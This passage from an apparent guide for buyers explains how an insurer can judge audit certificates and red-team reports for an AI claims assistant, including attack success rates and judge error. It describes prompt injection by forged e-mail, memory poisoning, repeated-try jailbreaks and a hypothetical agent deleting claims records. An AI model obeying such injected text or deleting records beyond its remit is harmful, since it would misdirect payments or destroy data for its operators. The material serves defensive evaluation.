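A single accusation, even if true, doesn't show how well certificates work in general. Many merchants that take card payments online must pass regular scans by an approved company. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested these companies directly. They built an online shop called BuggyCart, in which they could switch 35 known vulnerabilities on and off, and hired six scanning services to examine it. None of the six fully followed the card industry's scanning rules, and the researchers obtained certificates for a shop that still had major vulnerabilities.

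The design is unusually clean because the researchers knew exactly what the scanners should have found. A buyer could check a red team the same way, by planting a few faults and seeing whether the testers report them. The team also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with its own tool and found at least one violation on 86% of them. That suggests weak enforcement, but it doesn't show how many of those sites later lost card data.

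Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, studied which websites seek certification. Adverse selection means that the worst risks are the most eager to sign up. A dubious shop gains more from a trust badge than an honest shop with a good name, so if the badge is easy to get, dubious shops will collect it. Edelman used automated tests for spam and harmful downloads to compare sites that carried the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known scheme, with other popular sites. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. He did not find the same pattern at BBBOnline, a competing scheme with stricter checks.

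More than 90% of the TRUSTe sites were still fine, and the seal covered privacy policies, which are only loosely related to spam. But a visitor who took the seal as a sign of safety would have been slightly worse off than one who ignored it.

A certifier can also work honestly and still test the wrong thing. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) compared the security schemes used in banking with the Ware report, a 1970 American military study from which many of them descend. The Ware report treated security as a property of a whole installation, including its staff and procedures, whereas the later schemes mostly certify components. Murdoch, Anderson and Saar Drimer had seen the consequences in 2008, when they tapped two models of card terminal common in British shops and recorded card details and PINs. Both models had passed outside evaluation. An assessor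 of a claims assistant could make the same mistake by approving the model and the payment tool separately, without testing whether a forged e-mail can make the model operate the tool.

### Defence contractors that scored themselves

Some buyers skip the outside assessor and ask suppliers to grade themselves. The US Department of Defense has tried this on a large scale. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, and since late 2020 they have had to score their own compliance and post the result in a government database. A perfect score is 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

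MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, posted a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the US Justice Department (2025), its consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142. The company corrected the entry in June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It later admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Georgia Tech's research arm settled a case for $875,000, without admitting liability, after the government alleged that it had posted a score of 98 for a computing environment that did not exist.

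Cases that reach the Justice Department are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many scores are false. They do show that a score that was off by 246 points could stay in the database for more than two years.

The department's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. The requirements for most of these contractors stay the same, but many will now need an accredited outside firm to assess them every three years, and a senior official must affirm compliance every year. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. The second is scheduled to begin on 10 November 2026, when the department will start requiring outside certificates for contracts involving the more sensitive information. The program is due to apply in full in November 2028.

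Contractors still choose and pay their assessors under CMMC, which creates a commercial conflict of interest, although an assessor may not certify a company it has helped to prepare. It is too early to tell whether the new certificates will be more accurate than the old scores. There is better evidence that self-assessment is a poor way to find out how secure a supplier is, though it does work as a declaration that someone can be sued over.

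### Evidence that attestation helps

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, found some benefit even from self-attestation. US hospitals had to attest that they met a set of requirements, including an analysis of their security risks, to collect government payments for adopting electronic records. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that had not, then compared how the number of breaches changed in each group.

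Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, though they did not improve further in the following year. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by staff. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. The early rise may have occurred because hospitals that had just examined their security noticed more accidents, or because new record systems confused people. Either way, the requirement seems to have led some hospitals to do useful work.

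The British government reports a much larger effect for Cyber Essentials, its scheme of basic protections for ordinary companies. It says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But companies that volunteer for a security scheme probably install updates and train their staff anyway, and the comparison can't separate the effect of those habits from the effect of the scheme.

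The same difficulty affects most research in this area. Researchers see breaches only when companies discover and report them, and a better-run company may report more. Matching, as Kwon and Johnson used it, removes differences the researchers could measure, such as a hospital's size, but not those they couldn't, such as a determined head of security. Rahaman and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling the shop themselves, but they learned only about scanners, not breaches.

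The insurer needs to know only whether vendors with certificates are safer than vendors without them, not whether the certificate made its vendor safer. Suppose that one vendor in five is insecure, and that 90% of secure vendors and 80% of insecure ones have a SOC 2 report. If a vendor has a report, the insurer should lower its estimate that the vendor is insecure from 20% to about 18%. If the vendor has no report, the estimate should rise to 33%. When nearly every vendor has a report, it is useful mainly because a buyer can question the vendors that lack one and learn from reading the reports of those that have one.

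### What a buyer can check in an hour

None of these signs proves fraud, but two or three together justify calling the vendor before anyone relies on the report.

| Warning sign | Quick check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate text | Search online, and in other vendors' reports, for odd sentences from the system description | Vendors share wording for common controls |
| No exceptions | List the controls that the auditor could not test, and compare the reasons with the vendor's public news | A small company had a quiet, tidy period |
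| Narrow scope | Match the product, dates and criteria against the planned purchase | The product is newer than the report |
| An assessor nobody can trace | Look up the firm's licence and ask for its latest peer review | Good small firms can have poor websites |

The system description is the best place to look for boilerplate, because it should be specific to one company. According to DeepDelver, the Delve drafts had the same passages on cloud hosting for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with only the provider's name changed. A reader at the insurer can check whether the description would fit any other software company. If it would, the auditor may have learned little about the claims assistant.

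A report without exceptions is worth rechecking mainly when it conflicts with something the buyer already knows. If the auditor recorded no change in important roles during the same months that the vendor announced a new head of engineering, one of them is wrong. The auditor's testing methods also matter. The Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations rely heavily on inquiry, which means asking the client whether a control works and writing down the answer. For a control such as removing old accounts, the auditor should have inspected records.

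A buyer should check whether the scope claimed on a report's cover matches the tests the auditor lists. DeepDelver describes one report in which the company claimed an examination against all five categories of criteria, from security to privacy, but the auditor listed tests only for security, a mismatch that anyone who read the tests could have seen.

Tracing the auditor takes a few searches and one e-mail. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends checking an audit firm's accreditation, its physical presence in the United States, its business ties to the compliance software vendor, and the number of clients it audits each year. The number of clients matters because a firm with four accountants and a thousand clients would have about one working day a year for each.

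With the time left over, the insurer can ask for one document that should already exist, such as the penetration test mentioned in the report or the minutes of the last security review. A vendor that did the work can usually send it the same afternoon, perhaps with some names blacked out. The insurer should also ask for the records of a few of the 300 attempts in the red-team report on the claims assistant.

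## Defining the deployment before reading any report

Before anyone at the insurer studies those records, the people buying the assistant should write a one-page description of how the company will use it. If they read the test report first, they are likely to adopt the tester's idea of what could go wrong. Five questions cover most of what the description should include.

| Question | The insurer's answer |
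|---|---|
| Who can put text in front of the model? | Claims staff, customers, repair shops, and anyone else who knows the claims address |
| What can it read? | Incoming e-mail with attachments, and every customer's policy file |
| What can it do without approval? | Reply to e-mails and pay up to $2,000 |
| What would the worst credible outcome cost? | Dozens of false payments, or a leak of customers' medical and bank details |
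| How quickly would somebody notice? | A false payment: when the accounts team checks payments each Friday. A leaked file: perhaps only when a customer complains |

People tend to answer the first question too briefly. Text can reach a model indirectly, for instance in a repair estimate attached as a PDF, or in a comment a customer typed into a web form two years ago that is now in a policy file. An insurer's existing paperwork may not help. NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance regulators, has drafted a questionnaire that asks insurers for seven facts about each AI model, such as its use, risk level and effect on consumers. The seven don't include who can write to the model. An inventory is still a good place to start, especially if it records each system's inputs, outputs and degree of automation, as the law firm Foley & Lardner recommends in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC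 AI Systems Evaluation Tool*.

Base the answers about what the assistant can read and do on the permissions of the account it logs in with, because a vendor's brochure describes only what the product is meant to do. If that account can also delete claims, the page should list deletion even though nobody plans to use it. At an NAIC meeting in August 2026, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, an error staff can correct, with an agent that tries to be helpful by deleting the company's claims records to free up storage. Replying to e-mail also counts as an action, since a reply could send one customer's file to a stranger.

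The last two answers depend on each other. The $2,000 limit applies to each payment, so the total loss depends on how many payments go out before someone notices. If 20 false payments go out each day and someone reviews the payments once a week, the insurer could lose $200,000. A rough figure is enough at this stage. "Credible" means that somebody has a motive and the means, which here are an e-mail account and patience.

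### Claims that a test could refute

The insurer can use this page to work out the few claims that the evidence has to support. The main one is that an outsider's e-mail cannot trigger a payment or expose another customer's file. A vaguer claim, such as "the assistant resists prompt injection", would be useless because the vendor could dismiss any successful attack as unusual.

Even the insurer's version needs work, because the assistant's whole job is to pay people who send it e-mails. The team might split it up and add a claim about detection:

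- An outsider's e-mail cannot cause a payment that the insurer's written claims rules forbid.
- An outsider's e-mail cannot make the assistant send information from a policy file to anyone not named on that policy.
- If either happens, someone at the insurer will know within one working day.

A single forbidden payment from a dummy account would refute the first claim. That claim doesn't cover a customer who sends a convincing forged estimate that satisfies every rule, because the forgery would fool a human claims handler too and is a job for the fraud team. A tester can check the third claim by testing without warning the accounts team, but according to the current table, that claim is already false.

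The claim that a stranger "cannot" get money this way is realistic only if something other than the model enforces it because, as David C warned, some risk of prompt injection will probably remain in any product that contains a language model. For example, if the payment software pays only into the bank account already on the policy, a stranger gets nothing even if the e-mail fools the model, and an engineer can check that rule without attacking the model. If only the model's judgement prevents the payment, the insurer has to replace "cannot" with a rate. It might accept success at fewer than one attack goal in 1,000, with ten tries at each, and it should set that figure from its estimate of losses.

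These two routes need different testers. OWASP's *AI security testing* lists conventional security testing separately from tests of whether a model withstands attacks. Conventional testing would cover the payment software, but a vendor may have paid for only one of the two kinds.

### Why a finding about a model may not carry over

The insurer's claims are about a deployed system, while many published findings are about a model alone or in a tester's own set-up. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC meeting that a company may have approved the model but not the deployment.

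Imsirovic cited a UK AI Security Institute test of leading models on cyberattacks that take many steps. When the institute raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), performance improved by 59% without any retraining. The test measured how well models attack, so the insurer can't use it to estimate how well the assistant resists attack. But it shows that the same model can behave very differently when only its setup changes.

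The filters and permissions around a model can make a deployed system safer than the model alone. A filter may remove a malicious attachment before the model reads it. Limited permissions are more dependable, because they work even when an attack on the model succeeds. For example, if the assistant can open only the file that matches the sender's policy number and registered address, an attacker who takes complete control of it through an e-mail still can't read anyone else's file.

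The tools, instructions and memory that a deployment adds to a model can make it more dangerous. If a model in a chat window has no tools, the worst result of a successful attack is bad text. The same model can lose money if it has a payment tool, and it can leak policy files if it has access to them. A vendor instruction such as "Settle small claims quickly and don't trouble customers with questions" is reasonable customer service, but it also discourages the assistant from questioning a suspicious e-mail. If the assistant keeps notes from one conversation to the next, an attacker can plant an instruction on Monday that takes effect on Thursday. Help Net Security lists this kind of memory poisoning among the risks that OWASP's guide associates with advanced systems, along with attacks in which an agent with an ordinary user's rights invokes an administrator's tools.

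If an attack worked on the model in testing, the buyer should assume that it also works on the product until someone can name the control that stops it. If the testers' attacks failed, the buyer still needs to examine the product's tools, data and instructions, because the result is evidence about only the model.

The insurer also can't learn much from others' experience. Imsirovic cited a review by the same institute and the Bank of England of more than 177,000 tools for AI agents. The number of servers through which an agent could execute payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. He said insurers' agents were still mostly in early pilots.

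### Matching a report to the deployment

The buyer can now open the test report and compare it with the description line by line. Suppose the vendor's report on its 300 failed attacks includes these details.

| Line | What the insurer will run | What the tester examined | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.2 | 4.1 | Ask the vendor what changed |
| Configuration | Payment tool on, real policy files connected | Payment tool off, ten invented files | Repeat with the tool on and a dummy account |
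| Language | English and Spanish | English | Add attacks in Spanish |
| Interface | E-mail with attachments | Text pasted into a chat window | Send the attacks by e-mail |
| Kind of attacker | An outsider who can write as often as he likes | An outsider with one message per attack | Allow repeated tries |
| Kind of harm | A forbidden payment or a leaked file | A reply that obeys a hidden instruction | Check payments and files as well as replies |

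With the payment tool off, no attack could have produced a payment, so the 300 failed attacks are no evidence for the insurer's first claim. They are some evidence that the model ignores hidden instructions, at least in English and in a chat window. The tester did connect invented policy files, so the attack records may still help with the second claim. Someone at the insurer can check a sample of the replies for details from the wrong customer's file.

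Few reports will match the deployment on every line, but a mismatch matters only if it could make an attack easier. The old result probably still holds if version 4.2 has a new logo and a faster search box, but the insurer should treat the claim as untested if the version has a new model. If the vendor can't say what changed, it is more cautious to assume that the model changed.

It also helps to note on each report which party's part of the product it covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) gives separate advice to model providers, application providers, providers of orchestrated services, cloud providers and customers. An insurer with three reports on the model and none on the application has less evidence about the product than the number of reports suggests.

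The mismatch is worst when both the attacker and the harm in a study differ from those in the deployment. Suppose the vendor also sends a study in which testers posed as users and tried for weeks to make the model give instructions for a chemical weapon. They failed, which is good news for the public. But the insurer's attacker is a stranger who e-mails the claims address, perhaps writing, "The repairer's bank details have changed; please use the account below." The testers tried nothing like this, so the insurer learns very little from their failure. It would have learned no more if they had succeeded, because a model that a determined user can talk into explaining nerve agents might still handle forged e-mails well.

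*AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with the example of a bank that hires a red team. The team needs lockpicks to test the building, but carrying them would make employees suspicious if the team were trying to talk its way in. A bank that is mainly worried about con artists but hires lockpickers may come away with a false sense of security, even if the lockpickers do excellent work.

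### How much evidence a use needs

A company that buys forty AI products can't commission a red-team test for each one, and most don't need it. The buyer can decide which ones do from each product's deployment description.

| Evidence required | When it is enough | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence, such as a system card and the vendor's documentation | An employee checks everything the tool writes, and the tool can neither act nor see anything that employee couldn't | Drafting job advertisements |
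| A certificate with its full report, matched line by line | The tool handles customers' data or outsiders' text, but a person makes the decision or mistakes are cheap to reverse | Summarising claims for adjusters |
| A test of the buyer's own configuration | Outsiders can reach the tool, and without approval it can move money, disclose private data or do something irreversible | The claims assistant |

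If a use fits more than one row, the strictest row applies. A certificate for a different configuration or kind of harm doesn't satisfy the middle row, so the buyer needs a better report or its own test.

Published guidance agrees that scrutiny should rise with risk but differs on how to measure risk. OWASP recommends rating each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. Imsirovic uses five factors: the importance of the decision, how much the system can do alone, whether the company can explain its results, how quickly it can change, and how dependent the insurer is on a third party. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that draft guidelines from MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, use three: impact, complexity and reliance. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US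 standards agency, leaves it to each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

OWASP's guide to choosing testers instead sorts systems by design, into simple ones such as chatbots and advanced ones that use tools. Imsirovic warned that such labels don't show how much is at stake. An agent that makes narrowly defined changes to policies may need less governance than the same type of agent paying claims. Both approaches are useful if the buyer chooses attacks based on the system's design and sets the testing budget based on what is at stake.

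American and Singaporean regulators differ more sharply over generative AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, bases the rigour of oversight mainly on a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on it. The guidance is non-binding and aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, which leaves banks to choose their own controls for such products. By contrast, the final guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) apply to all financial institutions and all AI, including generative models and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028, and MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need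 further guidance, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

Neither approach lets a buyer leave the matter to its vendor. The Federal Reserve considers validation of vendors' products an important part of managing model risk, though it accepts validation by outsiders. Under the Singaporean guidelines, firms are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

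Buyers also have to decide whether to rate a use before or after counting its safeguards. In its draft, NAIC asks for the risk before any controls, so that a vendor's filter can't lower the rating so far that nobody tests the filter. Applied strictly, though, this approach would put every tool used in claims in the top row. A reasonable compromise is to count only limits that the buyer can check for itself and that hold however the model behaves, such as an approval step in the payment software.

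Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise auditors to check that a customer's audit schedule reflects the risk of each use, and give "mission-critical" and "experimental" as examples. An experimental use isn't necessarily low risk, because a pilot that pays real claims can lose money. Imsirovic also described how a successful pilot spreads to more people and uses before the company has adapted the process around it.

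If the insurer requires a claims handler to approve every payment, the claim about payments drops to the middle row, provided the handler has the time, information and authority to refuse. A handler who has to approve 300 payments in a morning doesn't have time to check them. The claim about other customers' files stays in the top row, because the assistant can still read every file and answer e-mails on its own. The insurer could move that claim down too by holding replies for approval or by limiting the assistant to the sender's own file.

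## Working out what an attack success rate means

Even when a report covers the right system, its headline number can mislead a buyer. Suppose another vendor offers the insurer a rival claims assistant. The original vendor's tester sent 300 attacks, each once, and reported no successes. The rival's tester reported an attack success rate of 12%, but it allowed 25 tries at each of 50 goals and counted a goal as achieved if any try worked, which happened for six goals. A single try against the rival might succeed as rarely as one time in 200, while the original's record of no successes in 300 attempts is consistent with a rate of nearly one in 100, so the rival could be the safer product.

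### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a buyer can compare two attack success rates only if both estimate the same quantity and each measures it validly. Nobody in medicine, they point out, would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. To know what quantity an attack success rate estimates, the buyer needs to know what counted as success, which goals the testers chose, and what the attacker was allowed to do, including how many tries it had.

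Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an older one, against the same model. They collected only one response to each harmful request with the older method, but 392 with their own, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising of these for the judge. If a request succeeds only once in 100 tries on average, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

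Chouldechova and colleagues tested plain repetition by sending 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% against the same model. The two studies used different judges to score success, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain much of the success that had seemed to come from ingenious prompts.

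Even two rates with the same number of tries can mislead if the goals are badly chosen. One of the 160 "harmful" requests was for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities. A tester of the claims assistant could make the same mistake by counting the disclosure of the claims department's opening hours as a successful attack.

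### How much the method can change the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much such choices matter. They ran eight attack methods against three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the results with three judges. The simplest judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger language model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing.

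| Judge | Success rate of a translation-based method | Success rate when asking unchanged requests 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 2.7% | 50% |

The translation-based method had the highest success rate of the eight under two of the judges and the lowest under the third. When the researchers read the final responses from one model, they found that 31 of the 50 had merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. The judges differed in more than strictness, since another method scored zero with the classifier and 37% with the language model.

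The repeated requests in the last column went to Llama 2. When the researchers made each of the 50 requests once, no judge rated any of them a success. After 100 repetitions, even the language-model judge rated half of them successes, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. So repetition did get past Llama 2's training, but a crude judge made the success rate look twice as high.

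Changing the attempt budget also reversed the ranking of two attack methods. On one model, a rewriting method beat a storytelling method by 64% to 32% when the rewriting method had up to 25 responses per request and the storytelling method had one. When the researchers allowed each method five, the storytelling method won by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the number of separate searches in the rewriting method from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

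Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or check the language-model judge against independent labels, and they used the same model to steer some of the attacks. A buyer can infer little from their percentages about a current commercial product. But the differences between judges are so large that a buyer should give no weight to a success rate if the tester won't disclose which judge was used and how many attempts were allowed.

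### What repeated tries add up to

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten tries and 63% in 100. An e-mail costs nothing to send, so the insurer needs the success rate for as many tries as an attacker could make before somebody noticed. The single-try rate matters little to it.

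The formula gives too high an answer when some goals are harder than others, which they nearly always are. Take 100 goals with an average single-try rate of 1%:

- If every goal has a rate of 1%, attackers achieve about 63 of them within 100 tries each.
- If half have a rate of 2% and the rest are impossible, they achieve about 43.
- If one goal works every time and the other 99 never do, they achieve one, however long they keep trying.

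Once an attack has achieved a goal, further successes at that goal add nothing to the rate, and more tries don't help with an impossible goal. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, the average chance of failing all k tries across unequal goals is higher than the chance at the average p. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate for any given average p, as long as the tries are independent.

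Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for strong prompt injections: 4.7% success with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had been equally hard to attack, a single-try rate of 4.7% would have produced 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100. Instead, the attacks still failed on more than a third of the targets after 100 tries.

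*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how the success rate of jailbreaks rises with the number of tries. It uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one, to describe how difficulty varies across goals. The share of goals still not achieved after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is estimated from the test results. When many goals are nearly impossible, α is small and the success rate rises slowly.

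This makes forecasting fairly easy, because each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the surviving share by about the same factor. In the Opus 4.5 results, that share fell from 66% after ten tries to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. If the pattern continued, about 21% would survive 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict success rates at 1,000 tries, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. A buyer can reasonably ask a tester for such a forecast if the tester recorded the result of every try.

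Feng and colleagues also found that the attack method that works better on a single try doesn't always work better over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method started with a lower success rate than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. The order of products could change in the same way, so a ranking based on single tries may not hold for an attacker who keeps trying.

The insurer can only put limits on the rival assistant's single-try rate. If all 50 goals were equally hard, a 12% success rate after 25 tries would imply a single-try rate of 1 − 0.88^(1/25), or about 0.5%. If attacks on six goals succeeded every time and attacks on the others never did, the single-try rate would also be 12%. The vendor might be able to fix six reliable weaknesses before the sale, but a small chance of failure on every goal would be much harder to remove. The insurer could use the tester's records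 to find out which case is closer to the truth.

A curve also applies to only one configuration. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the coding result would not have known how vulnerable the model was when operating a graphical interface.

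### What a run without successes rules out

The limit of about one in 100 on the original vendor's rate comes from a short calculation. Suppose the rate is p and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

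p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the statistical "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on the true success rate at 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, all 300 attempts would fail at most 5% of the time. One success would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, and three successes to about 2.6%.

A 1% bound is less reassuring if the attacker can try repeatedly. At an average success rate of 1% per try, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries could have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the vendor's clean report does not rule out that such an attacker will probably succeed.

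The bound is also weaker if the attempts resemble one another. Testers often start with a few ideas and vary the wording. If the assistant resists one version of an idea, it will probably resist the others, so the extra versions add little evidence. A standard approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent attempts by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wordings per idea and r is the correlation between results for the same idea, from zero (unrelated) to one (identical). If the 300 attempts were 30 ideas in ten wordings each, m would be 10.

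| Correlation between wordings of the same idea | Equivalent number of independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Nobody can estimate the correlation from a run in which every attempt failed, so the tester has to judge it from experience with similar products. A tester with no basis for a figure would be prudent to count each idea once and ignore its variations.

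A similar problem arises when the tester makes several tries at each goal. If the 300 attempts were 15 tries at each of 20 goals, the sample contains only 20 goals. The upper bound on the share of goals an attacker could achieve within 15 tries would be about 14%.

The insurer can reverse the calculation to plan a test. It was willing to accept success at fewer than one attack goal in 1,000, with ten tries at each. To support that claim with a test in which no attack succeeds, a tester would need about 3,000 goals and 30,000 tries. Software can send 30,000 e-mails, but thinking of 3,000 goals that differ in more than wording would be hard. This is a strong practical reason to have the payment software enforce the rule instead.

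### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All these calculations treat the judge's decisions as correct. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, calling a failed attack a success (a false positive) or missing a real success. Let FPR be the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and TPR the share of real successes that it catches. If the true success rate is t, then

reported rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t).

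Solving for t gives

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic error rates for a judge checked against human labels. The judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real successes. Its TPR is therefore 76.4%, and the denominator is 76.4 − 2.3, or 74.1%. A reported rate of 3% becomes (3 − 2.3)/74.1, or about 0.9%, and a reported rate of 40% becomes about 51%. With this judge, reported rates below about 9% are too high, because false positives outnumber misses, and rates above about 9% are too low.

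These error rates are uncertain. The researchers chose 400 of their 600 labelled responses so that the judge had flagged about half of them as successes. If flagged responses are rarer in an ordinary test, this sampling makes false positives look more common than they are, and misses less common. The rates are also subject to chance. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so if the reported success rate is 3%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.5%. A low reported rate may therefore consist entirely of the judge's mistakes, and the easiest remedy is for a person to read every response that the judge flagged.

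The insurer should ask about the vendor's zero for the same reason. A judge with a 2.3% false-positive rate would be expected to flag about seven of 300 failed attacks as successes. If the report shows none, the judge may have been less prone to flag responses, or somebody may have checked the flagged responses and removed the mistakes. Neither would be improper, but any successes the judge missed would still be uncounted. If it missed 23.6% of real successes, the upper bound on the attack success rate would rise from 1% to about 1.3%.

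False positives add up over repeated tries, just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, it would report a success for about 39.5% of goals after 50 tries at each, even if no attack had worked. The correction above applies to single responses, so a tester who reports a rate for many tries has to check the judge on the whole procedure.

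*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels for responses to five attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. In one comparison, a method that relied on very many samples had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after correction.

The people had labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, so the sample left out easy cases such as plain refusals. The judges would have scored better on a full set, but only flagged responses count towards a reported success rate. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Collecting several flagged responses for each goal before declaring success helped more.

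### One judge, two products

Using the same judge for two products does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet its labels give attack success rates of 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other.

Two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50% can score 0.46 and 0.60 if the judge makes different mistakes on each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 0.60. A buyer might pay more for the system with the lower score even though it is no more resistant to these attacks. This can happen with real products because some models refuse in an unusual way that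 judges misclassify as compliance.

The correction removes this error only if the tester measures the judge's error rates separately for each product. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology exam questions, with language models as judges. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) for each model, with a confidence interval. This difference is zero for a judge that guesses and one for a perfect judge. The correction divides by it, so a small value magnifies every other error. For one judge, the difference was only 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

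For the insurer's claim about payments, the tester can avoid most of these problems by checking the dummy account's records for forbidden payments. For leaked files, the tester can put invented names and policy numbers in the test files and search every outgoing e-mail for them. The search would miss a leak that the assistant had paraphrased, so a person should still read a sample of the e-mails. These checks are much more reliable than asking a language model whether a reply looks harmful.

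### Attackers who learn

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker changes approach based on how the target behaves. Defences that pass static tests often fail against adaptive attackers. The vendor's tester allowed one message per attack, so those 300 attempts were probably static. A real fraudster would see the assistant's replies and could learn from them.

These calculations also break down when an attacker learns from earlier tries. The formula for repeated tries works only if each try has the same chance of success, but an adaptive attacker's tenth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The rule of three fails as well, because 300 messages from someone who keeps adjusting the approach are closer to one long attempt than to 300 independent ones. If a skilled tester spends two weeks trying to break the assistant and fails, the result is valuable to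 the insurer, but the insurer can't turn it into a percentage.

The tester should report how many people worked on an adaptive test, what skills and inside knowledge they had, how long they worked and what it cost. A count of messages isn't enough. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two methods with the same number of responses from the target can differ greatly in effort, because one may use other models to draft and select attacks. They also advise against using the same judge to guide an attack and to determine whether it succeeded. An attacker program can learn to score well with that judge without achieving anything harmful.

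### Questions to put to the tester

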